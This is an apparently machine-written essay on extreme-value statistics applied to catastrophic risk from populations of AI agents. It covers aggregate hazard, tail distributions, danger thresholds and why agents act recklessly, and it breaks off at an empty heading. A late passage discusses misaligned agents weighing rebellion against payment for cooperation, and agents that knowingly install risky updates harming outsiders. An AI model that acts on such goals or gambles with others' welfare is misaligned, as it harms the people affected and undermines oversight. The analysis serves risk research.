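# Extreme-value reasoning about the most reckless agent in a large AI population

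## How the risk from one agent adds up over a population

Extreme-value reasoning judges a group by its largest or smallest members instead of its average. Hydrologists apply it to floods because a river overtops its banks in the worst year, and engineers apply it to the strength of materials because a cable snaps at its weakest point. It also applies to artificial intelligence (AI) agents, which companies now use to run code, send messages, spend money or operate equipment, as well as to answer questions. If any one agent could cause a catastrophe, the conduct of the few most reckless agents may matter much more than that of the typical agent.

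*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the high cost of training one system over millions of instances. It also observes that developers build and test AI systems in isolation. Such tests give, at best, an estimate of the risk from one agent. A government or an insurer would want to know the risk from all the agents together, and it is easy to make mistakes when calculating that from the risk of one.

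Here, an agent is one running AI system that can take actions, along with its instructions, tools and permissions. A variant is a distinct version of a model, made by training it, fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower set of examples) or editing its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Copies are agents that run the same variant. The deployer is the person or organisation that sets an agent's instructions, tools and permissions. If a bank runs 400 agents on one variant and a hobbyist runs one on the same variant, there are 401 copies and two deployers. The hobbyist's copy may be far more dangerous than the bank's if the hobbyist gave it wider permissions.

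Recklessness is any trait that makes an agent more likely to take a catastrophic action. It includes a high tolerance for risk, error-prone judgement and misaligned goals, so a well-meaning but careless agent counts as reckless. An agent's hazard is the probability that it causes the catastrophe in a stated period or number of actions. A single-trigger catastrophe is one that any one agent can cause, whatever the others do. Releasing a contagious engineered microbe comes close to this, but a market crash that needs thousands of agents to sell at once does not qualify.

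For a single-trigger catastrophe, when does the worst agent set the probability, and when does the typical one?

### The chance that at least one agent acts

Take N agents with the same hazard p, and suppose that they are independent, meaning that what one agent does carries no information about what another will do. A single agent refrains with probability 1 − p. All N agents refrain with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The catastrophe happens unless every one of them refrains, so its probability is

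1 − (1 − p)^N.

Now suppose a million agents each have a hazard of one in a million. There is about a 37 percent chance that no agent acts, a 37 percent chance that exactly one does, and a 26 percent chance that two or more do. The probability of catastrophe is therefore about 63 percent, even though the expected number of triggers is exactly one. Triggers beyond the first raise the expected number but not the probability of catastrophe, because one is enough to cause it.

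The total risk is very sensitive to N over a fairly narrow range. With the hazard still at one in a million, the risk is 1 percent for 10,000 agents, 9.5 percent for 100,000, and above 99.99 percent for ten million. To keep the total risk from a million agents at 1 percent, developers would have to reduce each agent's hazard to about one in a hundred million.

Running agents for longer raises the risk in the same way as running more of them. If the hazard per round (a day, say, or a thousand actions) stays constant, N agents over T rounds have N × T chances to trigger the catastrophe, and the exponent becomes NT. A hazard must therefore be given with the period it covers. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, cites the design target in commercial aviation, where the probability of catastrophic failure should stay below one in a billion per flight-hour.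 Navaie offers the figure only as an analogy, but if a million agents ran around the clock, each with a hazard of one in a billion per hour, the chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 hours (about six weeks) would be 63 percent.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can end it. In the model, E entities each have an independent yearly probability P of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is roughly 0.7/(E × P) years. Sotos mainly had in mind people with engineered microbes, but allowed that machine intelligences with the same means would also count as entities. The model makes the demanding assumption that the technology never fails once someone triggers it, and it treats defences only as a way of reducing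 E.

Real agents will not all have the same hazard. The general formula multiplies their separate chances of refraining:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N).

When every hazard is small, this probability is very close to 1 − e^(−S), where S is the sum of all the hazards and e is about 2.718. Only the total then matters, not how it is distributed among the agents. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) uses this to count an entity with three times the usual hazard as three ordinary entities. The rule works as long as no single hazard exceeds about 0.1.

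The approximation's error is at most the sum of the squared hazards, according to a bound reviewed in *The Poisson Binomial Distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019). For a million agents with a hazard of one in a million each, that sum is one in a million, so the error is negligible. But a single agent that is certain to act raises the sum to at least 1, and the bound then guarantees nothing. If agents are independent, an accurate total hazard is therefore enough to estimate the risk unless some individual hazards are large.

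The total risk also levels off as agents are added, because an extra agent changes the outcome only if all the others refrain. In the million-agent example, a newcomer adds only 37 percent of its own hazard to the total. Sotos uses this to argue that a dangerous superintelligence would add little to the risk in a world where many humans could already end civilisation. The arithmetic is right, but it is not very reassuring, because the newcomer adds little only because the risk is already high.

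### Average trait and average hazard

Recklessness and hazard are different quantities, and much of the confusion about typical agents comes from averaging the wrong one. Suppose that researchers could score each agent's recklessness as x, that the scores follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), and that x counts standard deviations above or below the mean. Suppose also that hazard rises steeply with the score:

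hazard = h × e^(3x),

where h is the hazard of an agent with exactly average recklessness. Each additional standard deviation multiplies the hazard by about 20. An agent three standard deviations above the mean has a hazard some 8,100 times that of the average agent. The 3 in the exponent is an illustration and comes from no measurement.

The share of the total hazard that comes from agents with score x is proportional to how common that score is, multiplied by the hazard from each such agent. The first factor is a bell curve with the shape e^(−x²/2), and the second is proportional to e^(3x). Their product is e^(−x²/2 + 3x) = e^(4.5) × e^(−(x − 3)²/2), which is a bell curve of the same width centred at 3 instead of 0. Half of the total hazard therefore comes from agents with scores above 3, which make up 0.135 percent of the population, or about 1,350 agents in a million. The 500,000 agents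 with below-average recklessness together contribute only 0.135 percent of the hazard.

The average hazard is e^(4.5), or about 90, times the hazard of an agent of average recklessness. If the average hazard is one in a million, so that the total matches the earlier example, an agent of average recklessness has a hazard of about one in 90 million. An analyst who measured that agent's hazard correctly and multiplied it by a million would report a risk of 1.1 percent, when the true figure is 63 percent.

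The analyst's mistake was to average the trait first and then convert that average to a hazard. Averaging the agents' hazards gives the right answer, because that average already counts the hazard from the 1,350 reckless agents. However, measuring the average hazard from a small sample of agents may underestimate it, since the sample may easily include none of the 1,350.

The more steeply hazard rises with recklessness, x, the more of it comes from a few agents. If hazard rises as e^x, the top 16 percent of agents carry half of it, and the average hazard is 1.6 times the hazard of an agent with average recklessness. With e^(2x), the share of agents carrying half the hazard falls to 2.3 percent and the ratio grows to 7.4. With e^(4x), about 32 agents in a million carry half the expected hazard, and the ratio is close to 3,000. If recklessness varies widely but barely affects what agents do,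 the typical agent's hazard is still a fair guide to the average.

Even when the few most reckless agents account for much of the risk, the single most reckless one may contribute little of it. With hazard rising as e^(3x), about one agent in a million scores above 4.75, and an agent at that level has a hazard of roughly 1.7 percent. That is alarming for one agent, but it is a small part of a 63 percent risk. Removing the worst agent would barely change the total, while removing the worst 1,350 would halve the summed hazard and lower the risk to about 39 percent.

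### Three populations with the same average

Writers on AI safety often reduce this to the slogan that the tail, the part of a distribution far above the typical value, matters and the average does not. Navaie makes a more careful claim about the evidence for a system's safety, which is that when rare losses can dwarf the usual ones, an average score measures the wrong thing and researchers should look at the tail instead. This is sound for Navaie's purpose, where the tail is the rare outcomes that are enormously worse than the rest. Applying it to a population of agents takes more care, because a single-trigger catastrophe has only one size and the average hazard already includes the most reckless agents.

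We can test the slogan on three populations of 1,000 agents. Each has an average hazard of 0.001 per round, though in population C this is an expected value. In population A, every agent has a hazard of 0.001. In population B, one agent is certain to act and the other 999 never will. Before the first round in population C, a lottery gives each agent an independent 0.001 chance of becoming certain to act. The rest become harmless, and nothing changes after that.

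| Population of 1,000 agents | Risk in one round | Risk over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A: every agent has a hazard of 0.001 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| B: one agent is certain to act, the rest never do | 100% | 100% |
| C: each agent has an independent 0.001 chance of being certain to act | 63% | 63% |

In both A and B, the agents' actual hazards add up to 1, so the two populations have the same realised average, meaning the average of those hazards. The risk in one round is 63 percent when the hazard is spread evenly and 100 percent when one agent has all of it. At a fixed realised average, then, inequality between agents raises the risk.

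For a fixed total hazard, the risk that at least one agent acts is highest when one agent holds all of it and lowest when the agents share it equally. Two independent agents with a hazard of 0.1 each give a risk of 0.19, while one agent at 0.2 beside a harmless one gives 0.20. The 0.01 difference is the chance that both of the equal agents act, which the sum of their hazards counts twice. More generally, the chance that every agent refrains is the product of their individual chances of refraining, and a product of non-negative numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal.

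*On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (Hoeffding, 1956) proves a more general theorem. Applied to triggers, it shows that when the expected number is held fixed, the actual number varies most if every agent has the same probability of causing one. Population A, where the probabilities are equal, produces none, one, two or more triggers in a round, and everybody survives the rounds with none. Population B has no such rounds because it produces exactly one trigger every time.

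In practice, concentrating the hazard in one agent adds less risk than the jump from 63 to 100 percent might suggest. If the hazards sum to S, and S is no more than 1, the risk is about 1 − e^(−S) for a large population of equal agents and exactly S when one agent holds all the hazard. The gap is widest at S = 1, where it is 37 percentage points. At S = 0.1 the risks are 9.5 and 10 percent, and at S = 0.01 they are almost identical. The slogan is therefore of very little use when the total risk is low, because the distribution of a given total hazard hardly matters.

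A calculation by Sotos illustrates the point, although Sotos made it for a different purpose. Forbes counted 2,755 people and families with at least a billion dollars in 2021, which might be enough to pay for a civilisation-ending plague. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating one, civilisation's median survival would be 251 years. If one of them instead had a 15 percent chance per year, the median would fall to 4.2 years, but the average chance would also rise by a factor of about 55. If the new total were shared equally among all 2,755, the median would still be only about 4.5 years. Nearly all of the fall therefore comes from the higher average, and concentrating the risk in one billionaire shortens the median by a further four months.

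In population C, by contrast, the agents' hazards are unknown before the lottery, and their average is 0.001 only in expectation. The realised average could be zero, 0.001, 0.002 or more. In a single round, though, each agent as seen from before the lottery acts with probability 0.001 independently of the others, as in population A, so the risk is 63 percent in both.

Over ten rounds, catastrophe is more likely in population A than in population C. About 37 percent of the time, the lottery in population C produces no dangerous agent, and the population is permanently safe. The other 63 percent of the time it produces at least one, and the catastrophe comes in the first round, so further rounds add no risk. The expected number of triggers over ten rounds is ten in both populations (if one imagines the world carrying on after the first), but in C they all fall in the cases where the first round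 brings catastrophe. A first round without a catastrophe proves that population C has no dangerous agent, but in population A it is only luck, and the risk in the next round is still 63 percent.

An agent with hazard p has a (1 − p)^T chance of refraining for T rounds. If each agent's hazard is drawn independently, its overall chance of refraining is the average of (1 − p)^T over the possible values of p. For one round, that average depends only on the expected hazard. For two or more rounds, (1 − p)^T is a curve that bends upwards, so its average is higher than its value at the expected hazard. Greater variation between agents, with the expected hazard held fixed, therefore leaves the risk over one round unchanged and lowers the risk over two or more.

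Sotos argued in 2017, without drawing this distinction, that any spread of P around its mean shortens a civilisation's expected survival, so the equal-hazard model gives the best case. His example was a single entity whose P is 1. That is right if the mean is the realised one, as in population B. But if each entity's P is drawn independently from a distribution with a known mean, equal hazards are the worst case for any span longer than a year.

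Nobody has a list of AI agents' true hazards, so any forecast must estimate how many dangerous agents there might be, which makes it closer to population C than to B. But C is reassuring over ten rounds only because its agents never change. If deployers replaced all 1,000 agents before every round, with a fresh lottery each time, each round would carry its own 63 percent risk, and the ten-round risk would go back to over 99.9 percent. Developers constantly release new variants and deployers keep changing instructions and permissions, so they can infer less from a record without incidents about next year's agents than about the agents that produced it. The draws may also not be independent, since copies of one variant can share a flaw, and that would change the figures again.

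### Where the idea comes from

During the Second World War, engineers on the German V-1 missile needed to know why a machine made of good parts so often failed. Erich Pieruschka explained that when a system needs every component to work, its reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities. Engineers now call this product formula Lusser's law, after Pieruschka's colleague Robert Lusser. Two components with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.8 make a system with a reliability of 0.76, lower than either. The same formula applies to a population of agents and a single-trigger catastrophe, because the population avoids the catastrophe only if every agent does not trigger it. A thousand components that each work 99.9 percent of the time make a system that works 37 percent of the time, which is population A's chance of surviving a round.

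Economists developed a related idea in studying public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. The standard theory added up individual contributions, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules are often more realistic. Under a weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution. For example, on a low-lying island where each citizen builds the dike on their own land, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. Under a best-shot rule, the community gets only the largest contribution, as when several people pursue one prize and a single success is enough for all. Safety from a single-trigger catastrophe resembles the island's protection from the sea, but it is strictly a weakest-link good only when one agent's hazard far exceeds all the others combined. Otherwise, the total risk also depends on the small hazards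 that the other agents add.

Hirshleifer found that people fall less far short of the ideal contribution under the weakest-link rule than under simple addition, and used this to explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour. The result is less cheering once contributors differ. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the same rules to computer systems whose reliability depends on the effort of many people, and showed that in the weakest-link case the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the reliability of the whole. For AI agents that person would be the deployer who finds precautions most expensive or has least to lose. (The unilateralist's curse, a related problem, arises even among actors who all mean well.)

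Varian also found that weakest-link systems grow less reliable as more people join, but only if the newcomers differ in their costs. If everyone is identical, adding people makes no difference, because the minimum of many equal efforts is the same effort. Under Lusser's law, the number matters even when the agents are identical, because each one is another chance to fail. A growing population of agents therefore becomes more dangerous in two separate ways, because it has more chances to fail from whatever hazard its members have, and it is more likely to contain a member far more reckless than any before.

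Extreme-value statistics deals with that last possibility. Kotz and Nadarajah's *Extreme Value Distributions* (2000) traces the field back to 1709, when Nicolas Bernoulli considered the largest of several random distances, and credits F. T. Peirce of the British Cotton Industry Association with first connecting the strength of a specimen to the distribution of extremes, in 1926. Emil Gumbel applied the theory to floods in the 1940s. The theory starts from a formula much like the one for catastrophe. If F is the probability that one draw falls below some threshold, the probability that the largest of N independent draws does so is F^N. If q is the exceedance probability, the share of agents whose trait lies above the threshold, then the chance that at least one of N agents lies above it is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Population C is an example, with the threshold at the point where an agent becomes certain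 to act. The formula requires all of F, which nobody knows for AI agents, but R. A. Fisher and L. H. C. Tippett showed in 1928 that the largest of very many draws, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three types of distribution.

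## How extreme the most reckless agent is likely to be

Fisher and Tippett's result lets an analyst study the worst agent without knowing the whole of F, because most of F stops mattering in a large population. The upper tail alone decides how the maximum behaves. (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the formula F^N to the worst of n queries that a language model meets.)

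### The three limits

The central limit theorem explains why averages of many independent draws tend to follow a normal distribution. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem does a similar job for the largest draw. Let M be the largest of N independent draws from one distribution. M usually drifts upwards as N grows, so mathematicians subtract a number b that keeps up with the drift, and divide by a number a that keeps the width steady. If (M − b)/a then settles into any distribution wider than a single point, the chance that it falls below x must have the form

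exp(−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ)),

apart from a choice of location and scale, as MathWorld's *Extreme Value Theory* sets out. Statisticians call this the generalized extreme value distribution. The number γ is its shape parameter, and at γ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)).

The limit is a Gumbel distribution if γ is zero, a Fréchet distribution if γ is positive and a Weibull distribution if γ is negative. The way the original distribution's tail thins out determines which one applies (Hansen, 2020, *The Three Extreme Value Distributions*). Tails that fall faster than any power of x, including the normal and exponential tails, lead to Gumbel. Tails that fall like a power of x lead to Fréchet. A distribution leads to Weibull if it has a highest possible value and its tail shrinks like a power of the remaining distance to that value. Engineers use the Weibull distribution, with the direction reversed,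 for the strength of materials, because no link in a chain can have a strength below zero.

The derivation is short for a Pareto distribution, the standard example of a power-law tail. Suppose the share of agents scoring above x is x^(−α), where a lower index α means a heavier tail. The chance that all N agents score below x is then (1 − x^(−α))^N. If we write x as N^(1/α) × u, this becomes (1 − u^(−α)/N)^N, which approaches exp(−u^(−α)) as N grows. This limit is the Fréchet distribution with γ = 1/α, and it follows from the same step that turned (1 − p)^N into e^(−Np) for the total risk.

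For an exponential distribution, where the share of agents above x is e^(−x), substituting x = ln N + u gives exp(−e^(−u)), the Gumbel distribution. The two substitutions show that, as the population grows, the worst case is multiplied by a power of N under the Pareto distribution but only has ln N added to it under the exponential.

### How the maximum grows with the population

A convenient measure of the worst case is the score that one agent in N exceeds on average. Hansen treats this as the typical highest score among N agents. If the agents are independent, the chance that at least one of the N exceeds this score is about 63 percent.

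| Distribution of the trait | One agent in a thousand | One in a million | One in a billion | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, with no score above 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | Weibull |
| Normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 | Gumbel |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 | Gumbel |
| Pareto with index 2 | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 | Fréchet |

The rows use different units, so they can be compared only by how scores grow along each row. Normal scores are in standard deviations above the mean, exponential scores are multiples of the mean, and Pareto scores are multiples of the lowest possible score. The bounded row follows one of Hansen's examples, in which the share of agents scoring above x is (1 − x)³.

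When a population grows from a thousand agents to a billion, its worst score roughly doubles under the normal distribution, triples under the exponential, and increases a thousandfold under the Pareto. Under the normal distribution, each tenfold increase in population adds less than the one before, falling from 0.63 standard deviations between a thousand and ten thousand agents to 0.39 between a hundred million and a billion. The worst score on the bounded trait barely rises. If the trait's ceiling lies below the level at which an agent becomes dangerous, no number of agents will produce a dangerous one.

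Heavier tails also make the most reckless agent's score harder to predict. With a million agents and a normal trait, the highest score falls between 4.5 and 5.3 in nine populations out of ten. For the exponential trait the range is 12.7 to 16.8, and for the Pareto trait it is about 580 to 4,400. Heavier tails also widen the gap between the highest score and the second highest. The median gap is about 0.14 standard deviations for the normal trait, while for the Pareto trait the highest score is at least 41 percent above the second highest half the time.

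The type of limit is a poor guide to the size of the worst case in a particular population. A lognormal trait, whose logarithm follows a normal distribution, has a fat tail but belongs to the Gumbel type. Its one-in-a-thousand score is 22, not far below the Pareto score of 32. The gap becomes wide only in much larger populations, and at one in a billion the scores are 400 and 32,000.

### Values above a threshold

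The maximum is a single number, and an analyst who looks only at the maximum discards everything about the second, third and hundredth most reckless agents. The alternative is to choose a high threshold u and study all the agents above it. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, give the standard approximation. Among agents that score above u, the share that also score above some higher level x is roughly

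(1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ).

This is the tail of the generalized Pareto distribution. The scale σ measures how far scores above the threshold u typically exceed it, and γ is the same shape parameter as before. At γ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ), an exponential tail.

The shape parameter γ controls whether the rate at which agents become rarer slows down or speeds up as scores rise. At γ = 0, one in 22,000 of the agents above the threshold exceed it by at least ten times the scale. At γ = 0.5, one in 36 do. At γ = −0.2, none do, because scores can exceed the threshold by at most five times the scale.

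The formula lets us extrapolate from levels that agents often reach to levels that they rarely reach. If one agent in a thousand scores above u, the score that one in a million exceeds lies 6.9σ above u when γ is zero, 61σ above when γ is 0.5 and 3.7σ above when γ is −0.2. A forecast of the worst agent therefore depends heavily on γ, even though all three curves could look much alike near the threshold.

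Raising the threshold changes σ but not γ, as *Multivariate extreme value theory* (2024) notes. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that safety training that shrinks every score by the same factor does not change γ either. If γ is 0.5 or more, the variance is infinite, and if it is 1 or more, the mean is infinite too. A Pareto trait with index 2 has γ = 0.5 and therefore no finite standard deviation, so it would be meaningless to describe an agent as six standard deviations more reckless than average.

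### Spread against average

Suppose that recklessness is normally distributed across a million independent agents, and that an agent is dangerous if it is at least six standard deviations above the mean. About one agent in a billion is that reckless, so the chance that the population contains at least one is about 0.1 percent.

If the average agent becomes more reckless by a quarter of a standard deviation, the threshold is 5.75 standard deviations away and the chance rises to about 0.45 percent. If the average stays the same and the standard deviation grows by a quarter instead, the threshold is only 6/1.25 = 4.8 of the new standard deviations away, and the chance rises to about 55 percent. The average would have to rise by 1.2 of the original standard deviations to raise the chance as much.

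Raising the mean moves every agent the same distance toward the threshold, but stretching the distribution moves each agent in proportion to its distance from the mean. An agent six standard deviations out therefore moves about six times as far as an agent one standard deviation out. This effect is well known in climate science. *An Introduction to Trends in Extreme Weather and Climate Events* (Meehl, Karl and colleagues, 2000) cites a 1992 result by Katz and Brown that a change in variability affects the frequency of extremes more than an equal change in the mean, provided that the extremes lie more than one standard deviation from the mean.

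A developer could make the average agent safer by one standard deviation and still raise the chance of a dangerous agent, if greater variety among agents widened the spread by a quarter. The threshold would then be 7/1.25 = 5.6 standard deviations from the average, and the chance of at least one dangerous agent would be 1.1 percent, about ten times what it was before. To cancel the effect of the wider spread, the developer would have to make the average agent safer by 1.5 standard deviations.

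Assuming a sharp threshold exaggerates how much more the spread matters than the mean. If hazard rises smoothly with recklessness as e^(3x), as in the earlier example, then raising the mean by 0.25 roughly doubles the average hazard, while widening the spread by a quarter multiplies it by more than 11.

The effect of stretching all the scores also depends on the tail of the distribution. If one agent in a billion exceeds a threshold, a 25 percent stretch multiplies the number of agents beyond it by about 800 for a normal trait, 63 for an exponential trait and only 1.6 for a Pareto trait with index 2. A modest stretch adds few agents under a heavy tail because the number of agents falls slowly as scores rise. Lowering the Pareto index from 2 to 1.5 has a much larger effect, multiplying the number of agents beyond the same threshold by almost 180.

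### Where a danger threshold might come from

These calculations assume that agents become dangerous at some threshold. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models such thresholds mathematically, but for a single AI system rather than a population. In the model, a control parameter, which might represent computing resources, autonomy or attack strength, fluctuates at random. Below a critical value, the system stays near a safe state and causes no loss. Above it, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant state, causing a loss that depends on the size of the jump.

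In Perrier's theorem, the probability of a loss greater than y, for large y, equals the probability that the parameter exceeds its critical value by at least some margin, which shrinks to zero as y grows. Limiting the chance that the parameter crosses its critical value would therefore be enough to limit the chance of an enormous loss. Perrier adds that if the size of the jump follows a power law near the critical value, the losses have a Pareto-like tail.

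The assumptions are strong. The parameter must have a real chance of landing near the critical value, the loss must rise steadily with the size of the jump, and the jump must become unboundedly large right at the threshold. Perrier presents no data. The two parts of the theorem are also in tension. If the margin shrinks to zero, the probability of a loss above y never falls below the probability of a crossing, however large y is, which means that every crossing causes an infinite loss. But a Pareto tail must fall towards zero as y grows. In Perrier's worked formula for the power-law case, the margin grows with y instead, and the loss then has a Pareto-like tail only if the control parameter already had one.

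A weaker conclusion holds without any of this. A catastrophic loss cannot be more likely than a crossing, because there is no loss below the threshold. If each of N agents independently crosses with probability q, the chance of a catastrophe in the population is therefore at most 1 − (1 − q)^N. This bound does not determine how large q is.

### Recklessness has no natural unit

Recklessness, unlike length, has no agreed unit, and the choice of scale can change the type of tail. If the exponential trait x in the table is reported as e^(x/2), each exponential score becomes the Pareto score below it, so 13.8 becomes 1,000. Reporting 1 − e^(−x/3) for the same agents produces the bounded row. The same population can therefore belong to the Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull type, depending on the scale a researcher chooses. The scale e^(e^x) gives a tail so heavy that the maximum has no limit of any of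 the three types.

So a bare statement that "recklessness is fat-tailed" has little content. But the objection does not apply to the exceedance probability. If a new scale ranks the agents in the same order, the same agents exceed the threshold once it is converted to that scale, and the most reckless agent is still the most reckless. A researcher who wants a scale with a fixed meaning can use hazard itself, which is a probability and therefore cannot exceed 1.

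The comparison of spread with average is less robust because it depends on the scale used to measure the trait. If x follows a normal distribution but scores are reported as e^x, raising the mean of x by 0.25 without changing its spread increases every reported score, and therefore the spread of the scores, by 28 percent. The figures of 0.45 and 55 percent hold on the scale where the trait is normally distributed, so a researcher using another scale has to convert them.

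The choice of scale matters again when a researcher extrapolates. In the million-agent example, the exact chance of an agent beyond six standard deviations is 0.099 percent, whichever scale is used. The Gumbel approximation, with its location and scale parameters set to match the one-in-a-million agent, gives 0.21 percent, about twice the exact value. Applied to the same agents measured on the scale e^x, it gives about 0.0005 percent, some 200 times too low.

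### Slow convergence and unlike agents

The Gumbel figures are off because a population of a million is still far from the limit. For normal draws, Peter Hall proved in 1979 that the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln N, and that no choice of a and b can make it shrink faster. In *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, Lei, Ma and Tian (2025) worked out the exact rate for the usual textbook choice of a and b, which gives slightly slower convergence. By their formula, the leading term of the largest error falls by only about 11 percent between a million draws and a billion.

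The Gumbel formula's relative error gets worse far out in the tail. *Improving extreme value statistics* (2014) finds that for normal draws, the ratio of the true chance of a very high maximum to the approximate chance drops rather quickly towards zero. The formula therefore overstates the danger from a normal trait, increasingly so at higher thresholds. It understates the danger from a lognormal trait. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* simulated the maximum of lognormal draws, and the results looked like a Fréchet distribution with a small positive γ, although the theoretical limit is Gumbel.

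A partial remedy, which goes back to Fisher and Tippett, is to replace the limiting shape of zero with one that suits the actual size of the population. For normal draws, *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019) gives this shape as about −1/(2 ln N), or −0.036 for a million agents. Using it lowers the estimate in the running example from 0.21 to 0.09 percent, which is close to the exact figure. A researcher who knew that the trait was normal would calculate the exact figure instead, but fitting the shape γ to data gives much of the same benefit automatically, because the data come from a finite population.

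The theorem also assumes many comparable draws, but real agents run different variants with different permissions. If one agent is far more reckless than all the others, the maximum follows that agent's own distribution, which could have any shape. The maximum's distribution can still be calculated exactly, because the product formula for unequal hazards also works for unequal chances of staying below a threshold. But the analyst can no longer use the shortcut of describing all agents with one γ.

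The worst score also depends on whether the draws are independent. *Limiting Behavior of Maxima under Dependence* (2024) shows that when they aren't, the maximum's limiting distribution is a generalized extreme value distribution passed through a second function, which reflects how the draws are connected. In the extreme case, if a million agents are really a thousand independent groups of identical copies, then N is a thousand. The typical worst score then falls from 4.8 to 3.1 for a normal trait and from 1,000 to 32 for the Pareto trait.

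### A rare subgroup

Extrapolation also assumes that the agents beyond the data are more extreme members of the same population, but they may be a different kind of agent. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* gives an example from human height, a textbook example of the normal distribution. For a billion women in North America, Europe and East Asia, with a mean height of 164.7 cm and a standard deviation of 7.1 cm, the normal distribution predicts that the shortest will be about 121 cm tall, with a 90 percent range of 119 to 123 cm. But Bridgette Jordan, an American who died in 2019, was 69 cm tall, about 13 standard deviations below the mean. Extremely short stature usually has a specific medical cause that hardly shows up in data on ordinary women.

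Giving the normal curve a heavier tail helps, but someone has to choose where that tail begins. For the tallest of a billion men in the same regions, a Pareto tail predicts 259 cm if it starts two standard deviations above the mean, 238 cm if it starts at three, and 226 cm if it starts at five. The tallest man from those regions identified in the document was 236 cm. Three standard deviations works well in hindsight, but few people would have known to choose it in advance.

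Didier Sornette, who studies financial crashes and other extreme events, calls such cases dragon-kings. *Dragon-kings* (2012) defines them as extreme events that do not belong to the same population as the rest. The idea came from stock markets. According to *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024), the largest falls from peak to trough were 10 to 100 times more frequent than a curve fitted to 99 percent of all falls would predict.

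Whether a small heavy-tailed subgroup sets the maximum depends on how fast its size grows with the population. Panov and Morozova (2021), in *Extreme value analysis for mixture models with heavy-tailed impurity*, studied a mostly thin-tailed population of size N with a few heavy-tailed members, whose share shrinks as N grows. If the expected number of heavy-tailed members stays finite, the main group sets the maximum and the limit is Gumbel. If their number grows faster than a certain power of ln N, the heavy-tailed members set it and the limit is Fréchet. In between, the limit can be a distribution with a jump, which is not one of the three classical types. When Panov and Morozova also put a rising ceiling on the heavy-tailed scores, they found six possible limits, as well as cases with no limit.

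If the main group's scores are exponential and the subgroup's are Pareto with index 2, the subgroup becomes the likelier source of the worst score once it has about (ln N)² members, where N is the population size. In a population of a million, that is about 190 agents, or 0.02 percent. The typical worst score among 190 Pareto agents is the square root of 190, or about 13.8, which matches the typical worst score among a million exponential agents.

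A subgroup can be far smaller than that if its ordinary members are already reckless. In the earlier example, a million agents have a normally distributed trait and the threshold is six. If one agent in 100,000 belongs to a group whose scores centre on six instead of zero, perhaps because of an unusual fine-tuning run, the group has about ten members and about five of them lie beyond the threshold. The chance of at least one dangerous agent is then over 99 percent. A researcher who tests 1,000 agents at random has a 99 percent chance of missing all ten. The scores would then fit a normal curve very well, and extrapolating from them would put the chance of at least one dangerous agent at 0.1 percent.

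## Why agents differ in recklessness, and when the most willing one decides

An agent may be reckless because it misjudges an action's value, because it is willing to gamble, or because its goals give no weight to the harm. Two agents can therefore have the same hazard for different reasons, and a measure that makes one safe may not affect the other.

### One decision rule

In all of these cases, an agent estimates an action's value by the standard of its own goals and acts if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the margin the agent demands before it takes a risk. It is zero for an agent that follows expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), positive for a cautious agent, and negative for a gambler.

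Suppose an agent running a company's computers could install an untested update tonight. The update would save the company $10 million but has a 10 percent chance of causing an outage that would cost other people $200 million. The expected cost of the outage is $20 million, so the update has an expected value of −$10 million, and the agent ought to wait.

An agent that mistakenly puts the chance of an outage at 2 percent calculates an expected cost of only $4 million, values the update at +$6 million, and installs it. A gambler might know the true odds and correctly value the update at −$10 million, but install it anyway because its threshold is −$15 million. An indifferent agent also knows the odds but cares only about the company's money, so it values the update at +$10 million and installs it.

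Better information reliably stops only the mistaken agent. Once that agent learns the true odds, its estimate drops to −$10 million and it waits. The gambler has no false belief to correct, so new facts would stop it only if they made the update look even worse, for instance if the chance of an outage turned out to be 15 percent and the estimate fell to −$20 million. The indifferent agent would ignore facts about harm to outsiders, though it would wait if it learned that the company had to pay for the damage. Better information could also make this agent more dangerous by helping it pursue its goals more competently.

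An agent's willingness to gamble is separate enough from its goals that risk aversion can partly offset bad goals. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proposal by Thornley and MacAskill to make AI agents averse to risking their own resources. A misaligned agent of this kind would tend to accept a modest payment for cooperating rather than gamble on rebellion. In the paper's version, an agent with x dollars has utility −e^(−0.01x), which flattens out quickly as x grows.

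If rebellion offers such a risk-averse agent a 10 percent chance of $1,000 and otherwise nothing, the agent values the attempt at about $10.50, so a sure $40 is enough to buy its cooperation. A risk-neutral agent would want at least $100. Raising the prize to a billion dollars would leave the risk-averse agent's price at about $10.50 but raise the risk-neutral agent's to $100 million. However, the risk-averse agent's price depends heavily on the odds. With a 90 percent chance of winning the billion dollars, it would want $230, and if success were certain, no affordable payment would be enough. Risk aversion therefore restrains a misaligned agent only while rebellion is risky for the agent itself.

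### The unilateralist's curse

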